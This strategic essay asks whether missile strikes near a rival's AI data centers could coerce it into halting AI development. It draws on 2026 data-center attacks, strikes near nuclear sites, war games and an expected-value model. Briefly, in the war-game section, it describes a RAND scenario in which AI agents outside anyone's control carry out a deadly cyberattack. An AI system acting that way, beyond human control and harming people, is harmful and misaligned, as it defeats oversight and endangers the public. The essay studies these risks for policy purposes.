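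Russia did not stop attacking data centers either, even after three and a half weeks of attacks and counterattacks. Overnight on 19 October, a day after the St. Petersburg strike, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a Kyiv data center owned by the telecommunications company Datagroup. The company said that the site was beyond repair and that it was serving customers from backup sites, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Russia had damaged another Datagroup center in September. The timing alone doesn't prove that the October missile was a reply to Ukraine's drones, because Russia was bombing Kyiv regularly.

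The wider campaign continued into late November, when Russian drones hit energy, rail and civilian targets, as Euronews' *Russian drone strikes hit Ukraine's energy, rail and civilian infrastructure, causing deaths* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether either country had reduced its strikes on data centers by December. Even if one had, it might just have chosen other targets.

Publicity probably made it harder for either side to stop. Russia mocked the Ukrainians who had lost their internet connections, Zelensky announced that he had retaliated, and a Ukrainian drone maker boasted on social media that it had disabled part of the Kaluga site. Israel avoided such publicity after Isfahan. But Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, and silence about a few data centers would hardly have ended it.

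### The effect on Russian AI

The strikes disrupted banking, taxis, deliveries and Yandex's AI assistant across Russia. Yandex has not disclosed whether the strikes damaged the supercomputers it uses to train AI models. Millions of users noticed that its services had failed but could not tell from this whether the chips had survived. An attacker would have the same difficulty judging how much it had set back an AI project.

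The director of a Russian digital rights group told the Associated Press that the strikes put the country "far behind in the AI race". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Russia was already three to five years behind the United States and China, so the strikes will hardly affect the global race. They will probably still slow Russia down, because the supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, an American product that Russia cannot easily replace.

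The facilities that Ukraine hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, as The Moscow Times reports in *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The earlier estimate of how long an attack delays a project assumed that the country's stock of AI chips doubles every year. If the stock instead multiplies by g each year, the delay becomes

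log(1 + f/L) / log g years

where f is the share of the chips lost and L is the stock the project needs, counting the stock before the attack as 1. Suppose that Russia lost 11 percent of its AI chips, which is only a guess based on its loss of capacity, and that a project needs 20 percent more than the country had before. If the stock doubled every year, the delay would be about a month and a half. If sanctions held growth to 10 percent a year, the delay would be about 11 months. A country that can buy as many chips as it wants has much less to fear from the same strike.

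Russia, like the UAE, responded by protecting its data centers and looking for alternatives. The digital development ministry worked with the defense ministry to protect the Yandex sites, and the authorities considered building underground. By 10 November Russian companies were asking for more capacity abroad, especially in Kazakhstan, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026). Some were moving services there and others only wanted backups. Nobody had asked Russia to cut back its AI plans, and there is no sign that it did so to avoid further attacks.

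### How far the comparison goes

In both wars, the victims already knew that the attacker was willing to bomb them. A demonstration strike in peacetime has to create that belief, and the 2026 attacks provide little evidence of whether a few missiles could do so. A peacetime strike would also be more dangerous than those attacks were, because it could start a war, whereas one more strike adds little risk when two countries are already fighting.

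Most of the targets were cloud or telecommunications sites, and none housed one of the world's leading AI projects. A government that expected such a project to decide its future security would have more reason to defend the site and to retaliate for an attack on it.

These events are better evidence about how owners adapt and about the physical effects of a strike, which depend less on whether the countries are at war.

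### Near misses and repair times

In March, a drone landed near Amazon's Bahrain site and damaged it, Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports. One zone there had a long power outage and continuing connection problems. Outsiders do not know whether Iran aimed at the site and missed or the drone was heading somewhere else.

A state that tried to land a weapon beside a data center without harming it would therefore risk misjudging the distance and causing an outage that its rival could not easily deny. The rival also might not recognize a deliberate miss. Kahn wrote a week later that Iranian drones or missiles had struck all three Amazon sites, and Iran's own news agency said that the Bahrain attack was deliberate. This was a natural reading because Iran had just hit two similar sites directly. In peacetime, a private message could explain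 that the miss was intentional, if the rival believed it.

The radar at Isfahan was about 20 km from the nearest nuclear site, so Israel could strike it without coming close to hitting the site. But a strike that far from a data center would be harder to connect with the AI project.

Recovery took very different amounts of time, depending on whether the owner was restoring a service or a building.

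| Site | Services and data | The site itself | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | Most customers resumed work in other regions; some data unrecoverable after six months | Repairs expected in the spring to take several months | Council on Foreign Relations; Tom's Hardware |
| Yandex, three sites | About 97 percent of affected cloud data back after a month; the rest lost | Full repair could take up to six months | The Moscow Times |
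| Datagroup, Kyiv | Continued from backup sites | Beyond repair | The New Voice of Ukraine |

The six-month figure for Yandex comes from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Most of the experts the Associated Press consulted in October expected repairs to take months or even years. Iran also hit Amazon's Bahrain operation more than once, so nobody can attribute the final loss there to the near miss of 1 March.

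Amazon and Yandex had both prepared to lose one site at a time. Yandex had practiced for it, but Ukraine hit three of its six data centers in four days. Most demonstrations would threaten a strike on a single building, which is the kind of attack such companies handle best.

An AI developer can keep copies of its models elsewhere, as some Amazon customers did with their data, but it cannot copy its chips. A developer with plenty of spare chips could resume training long before anyone repaired the building. The threat of a strike is serious for a developer with few spares, but carrying it out would leave the attacker with little else to threaten at that site.

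### Data centers on another country's soil

Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, hitting an American company outside American territory. The two host countries had to put out the fires, and people there lost access to their banks. The United States was already bombing Iran, so it is impossible to identify a separate American response to the loss of the data centers. In peacetime, an attacker might hope that striking a rival's data center in another country would provoke the rival less than striking one on its own territory.

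That would be a gamble, partly because an attack could make a data center's owner more cautious but its host country more determined. Amazon could send its customers to other regions, and it answers to shareholders who dislike long outages. The UAE cannot move, and its government sees AI as a replacement for oil. The attacker would therefore need to know whether the owner or the host could stop the project. At Stargate UAE, an Emirati company leads construction, OpenAI is responsible for the AI operations, and the chips come from the United States.

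A strike can also bring the owner's government and the host closer. The UAE got much freer access to American chips four months after the attacks on Amazon, although the administration had other reasons for granting it.

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine's data was safer in allied European countries because Russia would have had to attack those countries to reach it. Russian companies looking for data center space in Kazakhstan would gain similar protection, since Ukraine has no quarrel with Kazakhstan and bombing it would hurt Ukraine's diplomatic relations. The UAE offered Amazon much less protection, because it hosts American troops and Iran was already attacking it. The site that Iran threatened in April is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses some of those troops and had been an Iranian target during the war.

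## How a nuclear-armed rival might respond

In April 2024 Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Israel and its partners had just shot down nearly all the drones and missiles Iran fired at Israel. A state that struck near a Chinese or American data center would face a rival with nuclear weapons and the means to hit the attacker's data centers.

### What changes when the rival is China or the United States

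Israel's leaders feared a regional war in April 2024, but Iran could not have destroyed Israel within hours. China and the United States could destroy each other that quickly with nuclear weapons, so even a small chance of uncontrolled escalation is a serious risk.

Each could also respond to a strike on its data centers by striking the attacker's. The United States is planning several large sites, including an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana, according to Modern War Institute. If attacks on data centers became normal, a country with sites like these would have as much to lose as its rival.

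Israel and Iran had carried out covert attacks on each other for decades, so Iranian officials could dismiss the Isfahan strike as another quadcopter incident. China and the United States have no history of limited strikes on each other's soil, and neither can be sure what the other would regard as small. Modern War Institute notes that most of their data centers are on their own soil, which protects the centers from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Any attack on one would look very aggressive because of that location.

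The larger threat behind the strike might not be believable either. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If that is right, the rival would either doubt the threat or suspect that it was nuclear. The argument is weaker if an AI project depends on a few giant campuses, because the attacker would then need to threaten far fewer targets.

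### Ukraine's attacks on Russian early-warning radars

Ukrainian drones attacked a radar site at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 22 May 2024 and another at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, on 26 May. Russia relies on these radars to detect incoming nuclear missiles early enough to launch its own. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that images of Orsk showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

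A Ukrainian official said the strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations were meant to make it harder for Russia to track Ukrainian military activity in the south, according to a Washington Post report in the Anchorage Daily News, *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024). That explanation is plausible for the radar at Armavir but not for the one at Orsk. Acton (2024) points out in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* that the Armavir radar could see only a small part of the war zone, including Crimea, and that Orsk is too far away to see any of it.

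American officials worried less about Ukraine's purpose than about how Russia might interpret the attacks. One told the Post that Russia could conclude its ability to deter the United States was under attack. Acton feared that Russia might even think the United States had ordered the strikes to prepare for a nuclear war. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated publicly that the United States had known about the operations or directed them.

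Russia's nuclear doctrine at the time allowed for nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command and control system. Acton thought such a response unlikely because it would be so disproportionate, and considered it more likely that a worried Russia would make louder nuclear threats or raise the alert level of its forces. The United States has shown similar sensitivity. The Trump administration had earlier threatened that it might use nuclear weapons if someone attacked American early-warning radars.

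Russia's known response was verbal. On 3 June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response" and blamed Washington for failing to prevent the attacks. Three days later, Acton saw no sign that Russia had acted.

No agreement ended the danger created by Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars. Russia still had other radars, so it was not blind. Washington had told Kyiv it was concerned, though there is no public evidence that this stopped further attacks. American officials could also say that the United States had not carried out the strikes. They could not reassure Beijing in that way if the United States itself struck near a Chinese data center.

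### India's strike on Nur Khan air base

On 22 April 2025, an attack in Indian-controlled Kashmir killed 26 people, and India blamed Pakistan. Early on 10 May, after the two countries had been attacking each other for three days, Indian missiles hit three Pakistani air bases. One of the bases, Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, is just over a mile from the military body that does Pakistan's nuclear planning, according to Shah, Shahzad and colleagues at Reuters.

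Accounts of the damage differ. A Pakistani official told Reuters that the attack destroyed two roofs and hit the hangar of a refueling plane that was in the air at the time. An Indian officer said it hit a command center. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that satellite images showed two destroyed trailer trucks, thought to be command facilities. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, confirmed in December that the strike had damaged the installation and injured personnel (The Hitavada, *Pak’s Foreign Minister confirms India’s strikes on Nur Khan Air Base*, 2025).

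The strike's location suggested a threat to Pakistan's nuclear command, though nobody has shown that India intended one. Pakistan has long feared an attack that would destroy its nuclear command, and it reportedly saw the strike as a possible sign of one, according to the Express Tribune's summary of a New York Times report. Pakistan also believes that the BrahMos missile India used that day can carry a nuclear warhead, which India denies. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the military had "just 30 or 45 seconds" to judge whether the missile was nuclear, according to Outlook India's *Pakistan PM’s Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike*. He may have been exaggerating, since Dar told Reuters three days after the strike that there had been no cause for nuclear alarm.

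Pakistan announced operations against Indian air bases and other sites within three hours of the first explosion. Dar said a strike so close to the capital "left us with no option but to retaliate". India says Pakistan had already attacked 26 places that night, so the order of events is disputed. About two hours after Pakistan's announcement, officials told journalists that the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority that controls the nuclear arsenal. Later that morning, the defense minister said no such meeting was scheduled. BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* calls the retaliation and the nuclear announcement "dual signals". Michael Kugelman, a South Asia specialist, told Reuters that the nuclear announcement may also have been an indirect request for outside mediation.

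If so, it worked quickly. About an hour later, the US government said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spoken to Pakistan's army chief. Rubio then told each government that the other was ready to stop, and the two militaries agreed to a ceasefire by telephone that afternoon. India maintains that the two countries settled the matter between themselves, but *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) cites American reporting that US officials were closely involved.

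Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, argues in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that India and Pakistan need an outside party to help them find a face-saving way out of a crisis. A crisis between Washington and Beijing would have no outside power of comparable weight to play that role. India and Pakistan also had experience de-escalating, which BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes partly to "mutual confidence" that neither will force the other to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear escalation.

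Despite that confidence, they went further each time. Kimball and Liang write that Pakistan began an investigation after a 2016 attack on an Indian air base, that India bombed a suspected militant camp in Pakistan in 2019, and that it struck air bases in 2025. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) finds that the 2025 crisis went beyond earlier ones in geographic reach and in the weapons used, though heavy misinformation still obscures parts of it.

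India hit a base next to a Pakistani nuclear headquarters, and a ceasefire followed the same day. It came only after Pakistan had retaliated and foreign governments had intervened, so it is poor evidence that the strike made Pakistan comply with anything. Tasleem (2026), in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*, argues that Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not keep India from striking deep inside the country, and that they made Pakistan's own response harder because India might have mistaken any missile for the start of a nuclear attack. Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, compared the episode to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is no reason to pull it again.

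### What Chinese commentators said

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist Chinese newspaper Global Times, responded within days to the August 2026 CNAS report, which discussed striking Chinese data centers. He wrote on 5 September that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war. He called for retaliation against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States, according to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese report. He also called for a stronger nuclear arsenal, which he described as China's final card in a military confrontation.

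Hu is a commentator and does not set policy. He also said that his purpose was to deter an attack, which gave him a strong reason to threaten a terrible response. His article is better evidence of the domestic pressure China's leaders would face than of what they would order.

Other reactions were milder. The news site Guancha wrote that technological competition is no reason for war, but noted that a think tank's report is not a US government decision. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned that such a strike would risk a war between two nuclear powers. Kankan News published a Shanghai AI researcher's comments under a headline attributing the proposal to American anxiety.

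The two governments were preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety, planned for mid-September. A dispute over an actual strike could easily prevent or end those talks just when both sides needed them.

### The rival's options

Denying the strike and absorbing the damage would be the safest response, and it worked for Iran. Denial would be harder after a strike near a data center, because a missile landing near a large commercial site would have many witnesses. Pakistan's military confirmed the attack on its bases a little over an hour after it began. Denial would still be possible if the attacker kept as quiet as Israel did and the damage was as hard to inspect as at Isfahan. It would probably be harder for American leaders than for Chinese ones. Acton asks US policymakers to imagine how members of Congress and social media would react to an attack on an American early-warning radar.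 A strike beside a data center would be less alarming, but it would be no easier to hide.

The rival could instead retaliate in kind, with a strike near one of the attacker's data centers. This would look proportionate, remind the attacker that its own AI project was exposed, and make it less willing to carry out its larger threat. But most missiles that can cross the Pacific carry nuclear warheads, and the original attacker would have only minutes to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear. Sabotage or a cyberattack would not be mistaken for a nuclear missile.

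Retaliating elsewhere would avoid the other country's mainland but could draw more countries into the conflict. Hu's list begins with American bases in Asia. The Modern War Institute says China might also apply pressure in southern Taiwan, where companies are building AI data centers, and in the Malaysian state of Johor, where American and Chinese firms both have large investments. It considers a direct Chinese attack on Malaysia hard to imagine, but says that in a wider regional conflict Beijing could use diplomatic pressure to deny American firms access to their facilities there.

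The rival could disperse and harden its data centers alongside any of the other responses. This would carry little risk of war, but it would not amount to compliance. The UAE and Russia both moved in this direction after the attacks of 2026. Pakistan similarly strengthened its forces after the strike on Nur Khan air base, raising defense spending and creating a new command for conventional rockets.

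Finally, the rival could speed up its project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that threats of attack would deter AI progress, because a country might hope to reach superintelligence before the attack came. Iran did not speed up enrichment in the months after the Isfahan strike, but a bomb program offers no comparable chance to escape the threat altogether within a year or two. A government that already believed it was in a race would probably take the strike as proof that it was right.

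The rival seems most likely to combine several responses, perhaps retaliating in a visible but limited way, then dispersing the project and spending more on it. The attacker would then have run a serious risk of war and made the project harder to stop.

### What happened in war games

Players in simulated crises have sometimes attacked a rival's AI project, but no published exercise gives a reliable estimate of how often governments would do so.

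RAND runs two-hour exercises called Day After AGI, in which 10 to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Each exercise has two turns, and the situation usually gets worse in the second. In 2025, RAND ran one scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times with a total of 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The scenario begins after a cyberattack of unknown origin has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack.

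Players said that if China had launched the attack, it would be an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China, and all four groups thought a back channel to Beijing would help. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming made them lean toward more aggressive options.

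A demonstration strike would probably kill far fewer people than the attack in the scenario, and its origin might be obvious. The players' reasoning is still worrying. They became more aggressive because they thought more attacks could follow, and the attacker in a demonstration wants its rival to think the same.

In RAND's other relevant scenario, Two Moonshots, players learn that China has begun a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claims to have achieved it. Over six runs, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. RAND's summary does not give the number of players who favored force.

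The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In "quite a few" of them, the side that was losing the race attacked to stop the leader from developing radically transformative AI. The paper's example is a cyber operation, but it also describes physical attacks, more often by China, when American companies raced each other and neglected safety. Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

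"Quite a few" is the facilitators' summary, drawn from a structured interview with three of them, and they give no number. These attacks also tended to come near the end of the games. Players who know the game is about to finish have little reason to fear retaliation, whereas a real government would have to face it. The games probably exaggerate how readily governments would attack, though they may accurately show when the temptation would be strongest.

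In the games, players who disrupted a rival's chip supply usually slowed AI progress without stopping it, and relations between the teams got worse. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop AI together, someone commonly cheated.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the AI race between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding the option of a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI that neither can control. These results depend on the payoffs Root assumes, but they suggest that a shared fear of AI might do more than a missile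 strike to bring about cooperation.

### The attacker's calculation

The earlier formula for compliance described the rival's choice. The attacker has its own, because even a strike with a good chance of success may not be worth the danger. Leaving aside the cost of the missiles, a demonstration pays only if

s·G > e·W

Here s is the amount by which the strike raises the chance of compliance, G is the value of compliance to the attacker, e is the amount by which the strike raises the chance of a wider exchange, and W is the cost of that exchange. Dividing by W gives the highest risk the attacker can accept:

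e < s·G/W

Suppose the strike makes compliance 20 percentage points more likely, compliance is worth 100, and the average harm from a wider exchange, W, is 2,000. The expected gain from added compliance is 20, so the strike stops being worthwhile once e, the probability that it leads to a wider exchange, exceeds 1 percent. W averages mild and terrible outcomes, so it would be 2,000 if nine out of ten wider exchanges did 500 in harm and the tenth did 15,500.

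| Assumption | s | G | W | Highest acceptable e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.2 | 100 | 2,000 | 1% |
| The strike persuades less | 0.05 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.25% |
| A wider exchange is ten times worse | 0.2 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.1% |
| Compliance is worth ten times more | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Compliance is worth ten times more, but the rival values its project more too | 0.02 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1% |

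The numbers are illustrative, but the last two rows show the main disagreement. Someone who thinks a rival's superintelligence would mean permanent domination will give G an enormous value and accept a much larger risk of war. But the rival's leaders may value their project just as highly, which lowers s. In the last row, the lower s completely offsets the higher G.

The attacker should also include in s only the compliance it could not have obtained by other means. If a private warning or an offer of a joint pause would have achieved the same compliance, the strike only adds risk.

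The best case for a low value of e starts with the strong reasons nuclear-armed governments have to stop. Russia's known response to the radar attacks was a warning, and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire within a day. A data center is also less sensitive than the targets in either case. A missile that lands on open ground beside one does not threaten the rival's ability to launch its nuclear weapons, so its leaders would have less reason to fear that they would lose those weapons if they waited. The attacker could privately tell the rival that it would fire one missile and nothing more that day. If nobody died, both governments might prefer to argue about the strike through diplomats.

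Private notice is risky because it gives the rival time to intercept the missile or announce the threat publicly. The rival would also have to believe the notice. If the attacker hit an air-defense radar, as Israel did at Isfahan, instead of open ground, the strike would look like preparation for a larger raid and leave much less room for error.

The precedents also offer only limited reassurance. In both, as in the 2026 attacks on data centers, the countries were already fighting. Neither led to nuclear war or anything close to it, but two cases cannot establish that the risk is below 1 percent. Even if each had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, there would have been an 81 percent chance that neither led to it. It would take about 300 such strikes without nuclear use to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 1 percent.

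The escalation probability, e, covers any wider exchange, not only a nuclear one, and Pakistan was attacking Indian air bases within three hours. After a first strike on the Chinese or American mainland, the two sides would have no shared understanding of what counts as limited and no obvious mediator, and their officials may already regard a deadly cyberattack as an act of war. A several percent chance that the strike would spread seems more realistic than one below 1 percent, and on the basic numbers that is enough to make the strike not worth the risk.
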